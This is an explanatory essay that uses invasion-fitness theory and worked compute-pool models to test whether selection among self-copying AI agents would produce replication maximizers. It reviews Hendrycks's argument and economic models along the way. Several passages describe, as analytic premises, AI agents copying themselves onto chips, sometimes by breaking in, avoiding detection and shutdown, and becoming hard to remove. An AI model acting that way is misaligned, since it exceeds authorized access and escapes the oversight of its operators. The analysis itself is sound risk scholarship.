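# Invasion fitness and whether selection among self-copying AI agents maximizes anything

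## The claim that selection produces replication maximizers

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that survive and reproduce better than their rivals become more common in a population. Biologists developed the theory for organisms, but its logic does not depend on genes or cells, and some writers on AI risk have applied it to AI systems. They argue that competition among AI agents able to copy themselves would, after enough rounds of copying, leave a population of agents that copy themselves as much as they can. This argument can be checked with invasion-fitness theory, a branch of evolutionary ecology used to work out whether a rare new type can spread in the conditions that the established types have created. The theory includes definite results on when selection maximizes some quantity and when it does not.

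### What a self-copying agent needs

A self-copying AI agent is an AI system that can start further running copies of itself and must find compute to keep them running. A language model is physically a large file of numbers, called its weights, which does nothing until a machine loads and runs it, usually on specialised chips that belong to somebody. The agent therefore needs money to rent chips, or access to chips that someone else pays for, whether the owner granted that access or the agent broke in. It also needs time to move the file, set up the software and get the money or access for the next copy.

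Copying itself can require few resources. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a model might reproduce. An agent with a console and access to its own files can copy its weights and start a new instance with little more work than copying a file. If a model instead trains a new model on its own samples, each copy takes billions of tokens of text and days of processor time, and the new model acquires only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze also expects the size of current models to make their covert spread easy to detect, at least until hardware and algorithms improve.

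As Hintze points out, an agent that only makes exact copies of its weights replicates without evolving, because the copies don't vary. Variation has to come from another source, such as a developer training the model further or an agent rewriting the instructions and tools its copies start with. Ecologists call a heritable variant a *type*, defined by the traits its copies share. Two agents with identical weights belong to different types if one has a standing instruction to rent more chips whenever the price falls and passes that instruction on to its copies.

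### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish agents

The main source of the argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). The paper argues from the premises that natural selection may come to dominate the development of AI and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.

The premise about AI development draws support from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals differ from one another (variation), the different forms survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin stressed that these conditions assume little. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission, and resources need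 not be scarce. For example, if two bacterial strains divide at different speeds, selection occurs even when both have more nutrients than they need. By 1985 Lewontin was calling the conditions sufficient as well as necessary, in a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all the conditions for natural selection. They vary because many developers build them, and because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different jobs. They inherit because each generation copies, modifies or imitates the last. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses an older design and older data. They differ in fitness because people adopt some systems and drop others. "Fitness" here means how far a system propagates by any route, and for now most routes depend on a person deciding to use the system. A self-copying agent is the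 special case in which the agent handles that step itself.

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behavior that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The argument for expecting such behavior relies largely on comparing pairs of agents. An agent so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be disruptive is more likely to remain in use than one that operators can easily switch off. An agent that must merely avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally perform better. Hendrycks also concludes that several of the mechanisms that sustain cooperation in nature would leave humans out. Reciprocity stops working once people have little to offer an advanced AI, and kin selection, which favors helping one's relatives, would at best make AIs kind to similar AIs.

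Each comparison is plausible on its own, but it holds the environment fixed. The agent that cuts legal corners has an edge while clients are unsuspecting and few other agents do the same. The comparison does not cover what happens to that edge once half the agents on the market cut corners and clients have learned to check.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but dispute what is said to follow. Their forum essay *The Selfish Machine* calls the conditions the bare minimum for natural selection, which a wide range of processes could meet. In the academic version, they argue that where humans plan and select intelligently, even a ruthless market need not favor selfish traits. But they grant that AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies. This concession identifies self-copying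 agents as the case where the evolutionary argument should be strongest. Whether AI is close to that point was still disputed in 2026, when Boudry published a commentary, cited in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), calling evolvable AI not yet a Darwinian threat.

### A request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen questioned why Hendrycks's paper rested a probability of doom above 80% on verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models (*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Marginal Revolution, April 2023). He wrote that any such model should include two things. People will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and they can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, much as employers do with staff they cannot watch all day.

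Two other economists soon produced a model, though not quite the one Cowen had described. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines use a fixed supply of electricity to make both consumer goods and more machines. Software in each machine controls how its output is divided, and new machines inherit that software with occasional small errors. The model represents the "AI" as a single number, the units of output that go into new machines before any go to people.

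If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, machines that build too many machines fetch a low price, profit-seeking firms use fewer of them, and the variant dies out. If buyers see only a noisy signal of what a machine does, a variant that puts very slightly more into machine-building gains a small reproductive advantage. Buyers also become slightly more likely to detect it and pay less for it, but Ely and Szentes prove that as the variation gets smaller, this penalty shrinks far faster than the advantage. A small enough variation therefore spreads whenever the signal is imperfect, however good it is. In the only stable equilibrium, machines build only machines and humans consume nothing.

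Cowen responded to an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He welcomed it, writing that "we finally have a model of some of these claims", and then listed assumptions to change. Rising production costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Better contracts might discipline them. Mutant machines might also grow at the expense of other machines rather than people.

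The proof does show selection driving something to an extreme, but it assumes that machines vary along only one dimension, that output grows in proportion to inputs, and that prices are people's only defence. It gives no reason to expect the same result under other assumptions. The model also gives the machines no goals, only a number that sets how output is divided.

### Three claims that need separating

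"Selection will produce replication maximizers" packs together three claims:

1. Types that copy more become more common.
2. Selection therefore maximizes some quantity, such as growth rate or number of copies.
3. The surviving agents have replication as their goal.

The claim that types which copy more become more common is close to a tautology. Critics of Darwin have long complained that if "fitter" just means "leaves more offspring", then "the fittest survive" is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* sets out the usual reply, which treats fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and an organism disposed to have many offspring may by bad luck have none, so the prediction that the better-disposed type will probably spread is not empty. But someone who knows only that the winning agents will be the ones that copy more knows nothing else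 about them, such as whether they succeed by theft or by good bookkeeping.

A better copier can spread without the total number of copies increasing, let alone reaching a maximum. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) gives a numerical example that applies easily to agents. Start with a million copies of an old type and a million of a new one that is 70% fitter. After a while, there might be 2 million of the old and 3.4 million of the new, or 1 million and 1.7 million, or, if the total stayed at exactly 2 million, 740,740 and 1,259,260. In every case the new type's share has gone from 50% to about 63%, so we can't tell from the share alone whether the total more than doubled or didn't change at all. If the total stays capped, the new type's advantage is no longer visible once the old type is gone, because each agent of the new type then replaces itself once on average.

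In an experiment that has followed *E. coli* in flasks for more than 70,000 generations, evolved strains outnumber their ancestors when the two grow together. But Kokko notes that the evolved strains yielded fewer cells than the ancestor when grown separately, because each cell had become larger.

It is also unclear which quantity selection is supposed to maximize. Lecture slides by Hendrycks propose the logarithm of the volume of space and time that a piece of information occupies. Others might pick the growth rate, or the number of copies an agent makes over its lifetime. These quantities can rank agents differently. An agent that makes two copies in a day and then shuts down belongs to a faster-growing type than one that makes ten copies spread over a month, but the slower one makes five times as many copies. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, conclude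 that treating evolution as pure optimization works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple. Anyone who says that selection maximizes copies therefore needs to describe that feedback.

The claim about goals goes a step further. A replication maximizer is an agent whose goal is to make as many copies of itself as possible, and an agent can be very good at copying itself without having that goal. Hendrycks is more careful about this than some readers of the argument. He writes that AIs, like lions and parasitic flukes, may act as though they were maximizing fitness without intending to, and he raises selfish intent as a possibility that would make matters worse. The wording in the slides is looser: "a fitness maximizer is a dangerous agent" could describe an agent that happens to spread best or one that is trying to. Showing that an agent is trying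 to spread takes evidence about what goes on inside it, which counting copies does not provide.

### Density dependence and frequency dependence

Most of the trouble with the maximizing claim arises because each agent's environment includes the other agents. They can affect its growth in two ways, and food carts in a town square can illustrate both.

*Density dependence* means that a type's growth changes with the total number of agents. Every new cart on the square takes some customers from the carts already there, whatever it sells. Self-copying agents bidding for the same chips would affect each other in the same way, since each additional agent raises the price of compute for the rest.

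*Frequency dependence* means that a type's growth depends on which other types are present and how common they are. In a square with twenty food carts, a coffee cart does very well if the other nineteen sell tacos and badly if they all sell coffee, even though the square is equally crowded in both cases. Similarly, an agent that relies on exploiting a common security hole might prosper while it is rare, but struggle once so many agents exploit the hole that owners patch their servers.

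A population that cannot grow forever must have at least one of the two. With neither, each type would multiply at a rate that did not depend on the number or mixture of other agents. A type whose rate was above replacement would grow exponentially until it needed more chips than exist, and one whose rate was below replacement would die out. The only other possibility is an exact long-run balance between copies made and copies lost, but nothing would maintain that balance, and a small lasting change in the price of electricity would upset it. Kokko makes the same point about biology with the "Darwinian demon", an imaginary creature that matures at birth, never dies and breeds at an infinite rate. It would fill the universe at once. No creature has done so, so something in the environment must limit population growth.

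Selection among self-copying agents is almost certainly density-dependent, because the stock of chips and power is finite at any moment. Whether it is also frequency-dependent is harder to know in advance. Among organisms, Lewontin thought that selection which depends on the make-up of the population was common and might "even be the rule". The two can also be hard to tell apart. Heino, Metz and Kaitala (1997) observe in *The Enigma of Frequency-Dependent Selection* that once density matters, the textbook definitions taken literally make all selection frequency-dependent in the long run, though often only in a rudimentary sense. For example, if one type of agent can survive on more expensive compute than its rivals can, it bids up the price as it spreads. The mix of types then affects everyone's growth, but only through crowding. With the coffee carts, by contrast, the mix matters even when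 crowding stays the same.

In both cases fitness belongs to a type and an environment together, as Heino and colleagues put it. How fast a type of agent copies itself depends on which other agents are already running and how many of them there are.

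## What invasion fitness is and how it is calculated

A type's growth depends on the agents around it, so we must choose an environment before we can say whether the type will spread. Ecologists usually choose the environment created by the established type, called the *resident*. *Invasion fitness* is the long-run average growth rate of a new type, the *invader*, in that environment while the invader is still rare.

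*How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?* (Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, 1992) gave the idea its general form. In 1996 Metz and colleagues wrote it as ρ(X,E), where X is the type and E is everything outside an agent that affects its survival and copying. They asked readers to adopt this notation or devise their own version, because simpler notations too often mislead.

### Growth in a given environment

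The definition rests on a thought experiment. Put some agents of type X into environment E and let them copy themselves, on the assumption that E stays the same however many of them there are. If N(t) is their number at time t, then

ρ(X,E) = [ln N(T) − ln N(0)] / T, as T becomes very large.

A value of 0.1 per week means the population grows about 10.5% a week, doubling about every seven weeks. This growth rate is hypothetical because it assumes that the environment E, which includes the residents, stays constant, and no real population can grow forever without changing its surroundings. It is still a good guide to the real growth rate at the start, because a handful of newcomers among many thousands of residents barely changes E.

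The environment may fluctuate, provided it has no lasting trend. Suppose compute is cheap and expensive in alternate weeks, and a type doubles in the cheap weeks and shrinks to 40% of its size in the expensive ones. Then 100 agents become 200 and then 80, so the type loses a fifth of its numbers every two weeks, and ρ is about −0.11 per week. Averaging 2 and 0.4 to get 1.2 would wrongly suggest growth of 20% a week.

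Short-run growth can also be misleading when agents go through stages. Suppose a new agent must spend a week earning money before it can copy itself, and half of new agents fail. Those that succeed then make one copy a week, with an 80% chance of surviving each week. A group of 100 new agents falls to 50 after one week, then rises to 90, 97 and about 123 over the next three. After a few more weeks, the mix of new and experienced agents settles, and the total grows by 21% a week whatever the starting mix was. Invasion fitness is based on this settled rate, which gives a ρ of about 0.19. Mathematicians find the rate by arranging the weekly rates in a matrix and calculating its dominant eigenvalue, which here is 1.21. The dominant Lyapunov exponent extends this method to fluctuating environments.

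### Two types competing for compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Let the resident multiply until its numbers settle.
2. Read off the environment it has created.
3. Add a few invaders, too few to alter that environment.
4. Calculate the invaders' long-run growth rate there.

Suppose a pool of compute can run 100,000 agents, and let R be the share of the pool that is still free. Each type of agent grows at a rate of cR − m per week, where c is the number of copies an agent would make per week if all the compute were free. The copying rate is proportional to R because agents take longer to find a free chip when fewer are available. The weekly rate at which agents disappear is m, for example because they run out of money or an owner notices them and shuts them down.

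Type A copies quickly and attracts attention, with c = 1.0 and m = 0.4. Type B is slower and more careful, with c = 0.5 and m = 0.1. When all the compute is free (R = 1), A grows at 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 per week and B at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so a test of the two types in an empty data center would suggest that A is fitter.

If A fills the pool by itself, it stops growing when 1.0 × R = 0.4, with 40% of the compute free and 60,000 agents running. A few B agents added to that pool grow at 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.1 per week. If B fills the pool instead, it stops growing when 0.5 × R = 0.1, with 20% of the compute free and 80,000 agents running. A few A agents added there grow at 1.0 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 per week, so they die out.

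| Environment | Free share of compute (R) | Growth of A per week | Growth of B per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pool | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| A has settled | 0.4 | 0 | +0.1 |
| B has settled | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

So B can invade A, but A cannot invade B. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, explain why this combination normally ends in replacement: the invader spreads, and the old resident cannot recover once it has become rare. The slower grower therefore replaces the faster one. It does so because B can still grow when compute is too scarce for A. As B spreads, the free share drops below 40% and A starts to shrink, while B goes on growing until only 20% is left. (In this example a single score puts the two types in the right order, but that depends on how they compete.)

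A's speed gives it an early lead. If ten agents of each type start in an empty pool, A outnumbers B by about seven to one after ten weeks, and B doesn't catch up until about week 40. Someone who watched only the first three months would probably predict, wrongly, that A would win.

### Why every resident has a fitness of zero

Every resident has an invasion fitness of exactly zero, not only the two types in the table, as Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) prove in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* A resident persists, so its numbers do not fall to zero, and in a finite world they cannot grow without limit. Its long-run average growth rate must therefore be zero.

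This argument also holds when the size of the resident population fluctuates. The population might cycle between 40,000 and 80,000 agents, or vary chaotically, and its growth would still average out to zero. The argument holds for several resident types too. If five types persist together, each has a fitness of zero in the environment that the five have jointly made.

Any type whose numbers are holding steady therefore has a fitness of zero, however efficient it is. A has a fitness of zero before B arrives, and so does B once it has taken over. A graph of the resident's fitness through a thousand such takeovers would be flat. Metz (2012), in *Adaptive Dynamics*, describes evolution as an uphill walk through a landscape that keeps changing so that the residents always stand at sea level.

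This rules out one reading of the claim that selection maximizes fitness. Invasion fitness predicts the direction of the next change, but it does not accumulate from one change to the next. The 1992 paper states that "there is no general sense in which evolution 'maximizes fitness'", but adds that various special quantities are maximized under simplifying assumptions.

### Lifetime copies and early luck

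In a constant environment, one can also test whether a type can invade by using lifetime copies, R0, the average number of copies that an agent makes over its whole existence. R0 is unrelated to R, the free share of compute. The growth rate r is positive when R0 is above 1, zero when R0 equals 1, and negative when R0 is below 1.

An agent of a type like A or B disappears at rate m, so it lasts 1/m weeks on average. It makes cR copies a week, so R0 = cR/m. R0 is above 1 whenever cR is greater than m, which is also when cR − m is positive.

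The general proof, which Gyllenberg and colleagues set out, uses an equation from human demography. Let k(a) be the average rate at which an agent makes copies a weeks after it started, counting agents that have already disappeared as making none. Today's new copies come from parents that started at various times in the past. In a population growing at rate r, the number of agents that started a weeks ago was smaller than the number starting today by a factor of e^(−ra). The numbers are consistent only if

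∫ e^(−ra) k(a) da = 1, summing over all ages a.

The left-hand side equals R0 when r is zero, and it shrinks as r rises. Since it must equal 1, r is positive if R0 is above 1 and negative if R0 is below 1.

The two measures give the same result for whether a type grows, but they can rank types differently. In the empty pool, A grows faster than B, but an A agent makes 2.5 copies in its lifetime and a B agent makes 5. In the environment that A creates, a B agent makes 2 copies and an A agent makes 1.

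Two copies per lifetime is only an average, and a new type might begin with a single agent that could be shut down on its first day. Dieckmann (1996), in *Can adaptive dynamics invade?*, therefore writes only that a type with a positive growth rate when rare "has a chance" to replace the resident. In A's environment, a B agent copies itself at a rate of 0.2 per week and disappears at a rate of 0.1 per week. If these rates are constant, the probability that a line founded by one agent dies out is the rate of loss divided by the rate of copying, which is one half here. With ten founders, the probability that all ten lines die out is less than one in a thousand.

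Types with a slight advantage usually disappear. If R0 is 1.02, a line founded by one agent has about a 2% chance of becoming established. In the lecture slides *How should we define fitness for general ecological scenarios?*, Metz approximates the probability of invading in such cases as 2 ln R0 / σ², where σ² is the variance in lifetime copies. A type in which a few lucky agents make most of the copies is therefore more likely to die out early than one whose agents all make about the same number. If invasion fitness is zero or negative, the probability of invading is zero.

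### Evolutionarily stable strategies

If B replaces A, another type might then replace B. The process stops when the resident is a type that no available alternative can invade. Biologists call such a type an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. The word "strategy" comes from game theory and here just means a type.

Metz and colleagues define the ESS by a condition that a type has to meet in its own environment. Write E(X) for the environment that type X creates as a resident, and best(E) for the type with the highest growth rate in environment E. An ESS is a type X* for which

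best(E(X*)) = X*.

X* has the highest fitness of any available type in the environment that X* creates. A resident's own fitness is always zero, so no other available type can have a positive fitness there.

Two more types show why the condition takes this circular form. Let C have c = 0.8 and m = 0.2, and let D, the slowest of the four, have c = 0.3 and m = 0.09. When A is the resident and 40% of the compute is free, C grows fastest, at 0.12 per week compared with 0.10 for B. But C is not an ESS, because it leaves 25% of the compute free when it takes over, and B can still grow there at 0.025 per week. When B is the resident, the other three types all shrink. Choosing the type that grows fastest under present conditions would have led to C, because that method ignores how C changes those conditions.

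Metz and colleagues note that biologists often wrote that evolution maximizes R0 and then added that density dependence keeps R0 equal to 1. Both statements can be true once the environment, E, is explicit. In the environment that B creates, B agents have the highest R0, at exactly 1 copy per lifetime, while C agents average 0.8, D agents about 0.67 and A agents 0.5.

An ESS is relative to the types that can arise. A type with B's copying speed and half its rate of loss would invade B. Evolution may also never reach an ESS. Suppose agents earn most of their money by trading with others that use the same data format. A format that everyone uses may resist invasion by any other, but when only a few agents use it, they have almost nobody to trade with. Geritz and colleagues treat resistance to invasion and reachability by small steps as independent properties, which can occur in any combination.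 For this reason, Metz prefers to read the middle "S" in the acronym as "steady" instead of "stable".

### Pairwise invasibility plots

Researchers often show all these comparisons in a *pairwise invasibility plot*, with the resident's trait on the horizontal axis and the invader's trait on the vertical axis. Each point represents one pairing and is marked plus if the invader's fitness is positive and minus if it is negative. The table below is a coarse version for the four types, in order of copying speed, and shows the growth rates rather than just their signs.

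| Invader | Resident D (c = 0.3) | Resident B (c = 0.5) | Resident C (c = 0.8) | Resident A (c = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0 |
| C | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.12 |
| B | +0.05 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.10 |
| D | 0 | −0.03 | −0.015 | +0.03 |

Each resident's column shows which types can invade it. The diagonal from bottom left to top right is all zeros because it pairs each type with itself. Apart from that zero, the numbers in B's column are all negative, so B is the ESS. The numbers in B's row are all positive apart from the same zero, so a few B agents could invade any of the other residents.

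If new types differ only slightly from their parents, only the cells next to the diagonal matter. A population starting at A would move to C and then to B, and one starting at D would move straight to B. Small changes would therefore lead to the ESS from either side.

The plot also shows whether two types could coexist. If the cell where one type invades the other and the cell with their roles swapped are both positive, each type can recover when it is rare, and the two will usually persist together. No pair in this table meets that condition.

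When a trait varies continuously, the cells merge into shaded regions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg, 2013) works through a population in which the birth rate evolves and crowding adds the same death rate to every type. A type with birth rate b also has an additional death rate of 0.1 × e^b. The invader's fitness is its birth rate minus this additional death rate, less the same difference for the resident. When the resident's birth rate is 1, invaders with birth rates between 1 and about 3.2 have positive fitness. That range narrows as the resident's birth rate rises, and it vanishes at about 2.3, where any further increase would add more deaths than births. On the plot, the edge of the plus region crosses the diagonal at this point, which is the ESS.

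A population can evolve by small steps to a crossing that is not an ESS. Types on both sides of the crossing can then invade, so one type can split into two.

### What the method assumes

The calculation is simple because it leaves a good deal out. It relies on these assumptions:

- Populations are large and fairly well mixed, so that each agent is affected by many others and no single one of them matters much.
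- Invaders start out rare, so that the residents alone determine the environment the invaders meet.
- Copying is faithful, so that an agent's copies belong to the same type as the agent.
- The ecology settles between invasions. New types arise so seldom that the population has adjusted to one before the next appears.
- The settled state may fluctuate but has no lasting trend, and a given set of residents always ends up in the same one.

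Biologists can relax some of these assumptions. For example, when individuals deal repeatedly with the same few neighbors, an invader quickly changes the conditions it meets, and the theory of selection among relatives can sometimes handle such cases. The assumption that the ecology settles first is probably the one that real populations break most often. Metz concedes that it holds "only rather rarely", but argues that results based on it are often fair approximations if one wants only the broad course of evolution.

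Even when the assumptions hold, an invader's growth while rare does not always predict what happens once it is common. Metz describes an artificial case in which two populations benefit each other and each can invade the other. Instead of coexisting, they can boost each other's numbers past a threshold beyond which a population dies out in the next generation. Dieckmann mentions a less contrived case, a model of when salmon reproduce, in which a rare type's growth rate did not seem to be enough to predict whether it would take over.

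## When selection does maximize something

Every resident has an invasion fitness of zero, so invasion fitness cannot increase from one takeover to the next, but some other quantity may. In the compute example, the type that can get by on the least free compute always wins, whichever of the four types are available, so a single score ranks them. Metz and colleagues worked out exactly when a population has such a score.

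### The theorem

An *optimization principle* is a function ψ (psi) that gives each type X a score ψ(X), such that evolution ends at the highest available score no matter which types can arise. A *pessimization principle* is a function φ (phi) that gives each environment E a score φ(E), such that evolution ends in the lowest-scoring environment that the available types can create.

Metz and colleagues prove that a population has an optimization principle if and only if traits affect the sign of fitness through one number, with a higher number always better. They also prove that this happens if and only if the environment affects the sign of fitness through one number, again with higher always better. When these conditions hold, one can choose the two scores so that

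sign ρ(X,E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

Here ρ(X,E) is invasion fitness, and "sign" means whether a quantity is positive, zero or negative. The score ψ(X) measures how well a type copes with hardship, and φ(E) measures how generous an environment is. A type grows when their sum is positive. E includes only environments that some resident can create, so an empty data center does not count.

The two scores are linked. If E(X) is the environment that X creates as a resident, then X neither grows nor shrinks there, and so

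ψ(X) = −φ(E(X)).

In the compute example, a type grows at cR − m per week, where R is the free share of compute, c the copying rate and m the rate of loss. This growth rate equals c(R − m/c) and c is positive, so its sign depends only on R − m/c, which gives φ(E) = R and ψ(X) = −m/c. The ratio m/c is the free share at which a type just replaces its losses.

| Type | Copying rate c | Rate of loss m | Free share it can just survive on (m/c) | Score ψ |
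|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

These four scores correctly predict the outcomes of all twelve pairings of an invader with a different resident. For instance, when C is the resident, 25% of the compute is free. B needs only 20%, so it grows, while D needs 30% and dies out. We can predict these outcomes without staging the contests, by running each type alone and measuring how much compute it leaves free.

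The score does not measure how fast a type will spread. When A is the resident, C grows faster than B despite B's higher score, because c affects the size of the growth rate but not its sign. Only the order of the scores matters, so any function that ranks the types in the same order would work equally well. One is c/m, the number of copies an agent would make over its lifetime in an empty pool.

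So selection does maximize something in this example, namely tolerance of scarcity, and the fastest copier, A, comes last.

### Why the two conditions are equivalent

If an agent's traits can be reduced to one number, its environment can be too, even if the agent has dozens of traits and its environment varies in dozens of ways. This is not obvious, but the proof is short.

Suppose first that a type's traits affect its growth only through a score, and that a higher score always means faster growth. Each environment then has a pass mark, the score at which a type's numbers hold steady. Types that score above it grow, and types that score below it shrink. The environment therefore affects which types can grow only through its pass mark, and φ(E) is the negative of that pass mark.

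Suppose instead that the environment matters only through one number, and that every type does better when that number is higher. Each type then has a break-even level, which is the level it creates as a resident. It grows in any environment above that level and shrinks in any environment below it. The function ψ(X) is the negative of type X's break-even level.

The remaining step is to show that any score that correctly predicts where evolution ends must fit the formula. Metz and colleagues do this with the smallest possible constraint, which allows only two types to arise. A score that is right under every constraint must be right here too, so the type with the higher score must be able to invade the other, and the other must be unable to invade it. Applying this to every possible pair determines the sign of each type's fitness in each resident's environment, and these are the only environments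 the theorem covers.

Two types can therefore never each invade the other, since each would need the higher score. Gyllenberg and colleagues add that in all the models with an optimization principle they have come across, a successful invader also replaces the resident. The score then rises with every takeover, and evolution moves towards the ESS. Without an optimization principle, evolution might not be able to reach an ESS.

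Evolution can still stop before reaching the highest score. If new types differ only slightly from their parents, a population may settle on a type that beats all similar types but would lose to a very different one. Metz and colleagues show that the population will reach the highest score if mutation can produce any available type in one step, or if the score changes smoothly and has no lower peaks.

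### The worst environment that a type can endure

Because ψ(X) equals −φ(E(X)), whenever the resident's score rises, the environment's score falls by the same amount. If C replaces A and B then replaces C, the free share of compute drops from 40% to 25% and then to 20%. No available type can persist with less than 20% free, so the process stops there. Gyllenberg and colleagues describe the end state as the worst attainable world, occupied by whatever can only just cope with it. Metz and colleagues also use the name *Verelendungs* principle, from a German word for a slide into misery.

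"Worst" here means least favorable to the agents' growth. The owners of the chips might be happy with a pool that is 80% full.

Diekmann (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, illustrates the principle with a chemostat, a laboratory vessel in which microbes live on a steady inflow of nutrients. Fluid leaves at the same rate D, carrying microbes with it, so a type persists only if it multiplies fast enough to make up for that loss. One nutrient, such as phosphate, is in short supply. A type breaks even when the concentration of that nutrient is

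S = 1 / [a(η/D − h)],

where η is how efficiently it turns nutrient into new cells, a is how readily it takes up nutrient when little is around, and h is the time it needs to process each unit. If efficiency costs nothing, selection simply raises it, and the nutrient becomes scarcer with every takeover.

Diekmann then supposes that more efficient types take longer to process each unit. For example, let a and D equal 1 and h equal η²/4. Types with efficiencies of 1, 2 and 3 then break even at nutrient concentrations of about 1.33, 1 and 1.33, so selection favors the type with an efficiency of 2. This type's combination of efficiency and processing speed lets it survive on the least nutrient, although neither trait is at its maximum.

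The pessimization principle generalizes two older rules about populations that settle at a steady level:

- Selection minimizes a limiting resource. This holds if the residents affect a newcomer's growth only through the amount of that resource they leave, and if every type grows better when there is more of it.
- Selection maximizes total population density. This holds if a larger total lowers everyone's growth and if the population affects growth in no other way.

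The compute example satisfies both rules because every agent occupies the same amount of compute, so the type that leaves the least compute free also has the most agents. When agents differ in size, these can be two different types. Calvez and Lam (2018), in *Uniqueness of the viscosity solution of a constrained Hamilton-Jacobi equation*, use a model in which each type burdens the shared environment by its own amount and growth depends on the combined burden. Selection in such a model increases the combined burden but may not increase the number of individuals.

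Whether selection increases population size also depends on which individuals one counts. In an example from Metz and colleagues, birds compete every spring for a fixed number of nest sites, and those that fail to get one disappear. Say there are 1,000 sites, half of all birds survive the winter, and each nesting bird produces three young. The 1,000 nesting birds and their 3,000 young become 2,000 birds looking for a site the following spring. A new type that produces five young can invade, and once it has taken over, 3,000 birds look for a site each spring. Selection has raised the number of competitors and cut each bird's chance of a site from a half to a third, but the number that nest each year is still 1,000.

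The same logic covers predators that share one kind of prey. Berardo and Geritz (2021), in *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time*, model predators with two evolving traits, which together determine how long a predator spends on each catch before it hunts again. Suppose that each catch yields the same number of offspring however long the predator spends on it, and that the populations settle at steady levels. More prey is then better for every type of predator, and a new type can invade if and only if it can survive on less prey than the resident leaves. Selection minimizes the density of prey, and two traits have become one number. (Berardo and Geritz show that this argument can fail if longer meals yield more offspring, or if the populations cycle.)

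### What counts as one number

The theorem can apply even when several parts of the environment change. In a variant of the nest-site example, birds without a site survive to try again, and the severity of the winter varies. The environment therefore has two changing parts, winter survival and the number of competitors. Producing more young is still an advantage in every environment, so the number of young is an optimization principle. The theorem guarantees that a matching score for environments exists, although Metz and colleagues say that nobody could write an explicit formula for it.

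Selection can also maximize something when the population is unsteady. Metz and colleagues analyze a standard model in which the population can fluctuate chaotically. Without crowding, a type multiplies by a factor a each season, and a second trait, b, determines how badly crowding hurts it. Selection maximizes ln(a)/b. A type that multiplies twentyfold without crowding and has b = 2 scores about 1.5, so it loses to one that multiplies eightfold and has b = 1, which scores about 2.1. A third trait, the burden each individual places on the others, does not affect which type wins.

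However, selection does not necessarily maximize anything just because a trait is a single number. The share of a food cart's menu devoted to coffee is one number, but whether a high share helps depends on what the other carts sell. The theorem requires that a higher number help in every environment that a resident can create. Metz and colleagues remark that the usual defense of optimization, that a more efficient organism is fitter, needs the qualification "in any relevant environment", which people rarely include.

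### Why the definition says "under any constraint"

An optimization principle requires more than a score that peaks where evolution ends. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that such a function always exists and is uninformative, because one can find the endpoint by some other method and then pick any function with its maximum there.

The score −m/c correctly ranks the types in the compute example even if B, or both B and C, are missing, or if a fifth type appears. Scoring each type by how close its c is to 0.5 also ranks B first, but it can fail when B is missing. If B cannot arise, perhaps because no developer builds anything like it, this score ranks D first, since 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than C's 0.8. C should rank above D, as it does under −m/c, because C can invade D but not the reverse.

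The requirement also fits how biologists work. They usually derive the score from the ecology and then ask separately which combinations of traits an organism could have. If the score holds under any constraint, they can revise their view of which combinations are possible without deriving the score again.

The same test applies to claims about AI agents. To show that selection had been maximizing something, an observer would need a score that predicts which type wins, both in the takeovers already seen and when different types are available. A trend among the survivors is not enough, because after a hundred takeovers the observer could surely find some trait, such as thrift or persistence, that the surviving agents had more of than their predecessors.

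### How often such a score exists

Gyllenberg and colleagues, who proved the theorem, call its conditions "highly nongeneric", meaning that a model chosen without special care will almost never satisfy them. Counting the possible invasion patterns among four types gives some idea of why. There are twelve pairings of an invader with a different resident, and each invasion can succeed or fail, which makes 4,096 possible patterns. Leaving ties aside, four types can be ranked in 24 ways, so a single score can produce only 24 of those patterns, or about one in 170. This shows how much a claim of optimization rules out, but it doesn't estimate how common optimization is in nature, because invasion patterns in real ecologies are not drawn at random.

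Yet textbooks are full of optimization models. Metz and colleagues say this is because modelers shape their scenarios, deliberately or not, so that an optimization principle exists. Gyllenberg and colleagues likewise blame a preference for simplifications that make the mathematics easier, and warn against treating optimization as the normal case. This is a judgment about the literature and does not follow from the theorem. In a later paper on competition between species, Rohr and Loeuille (2022) similarly conclude that optimization arguments fail in most cases, though they accept that some traits fit them.

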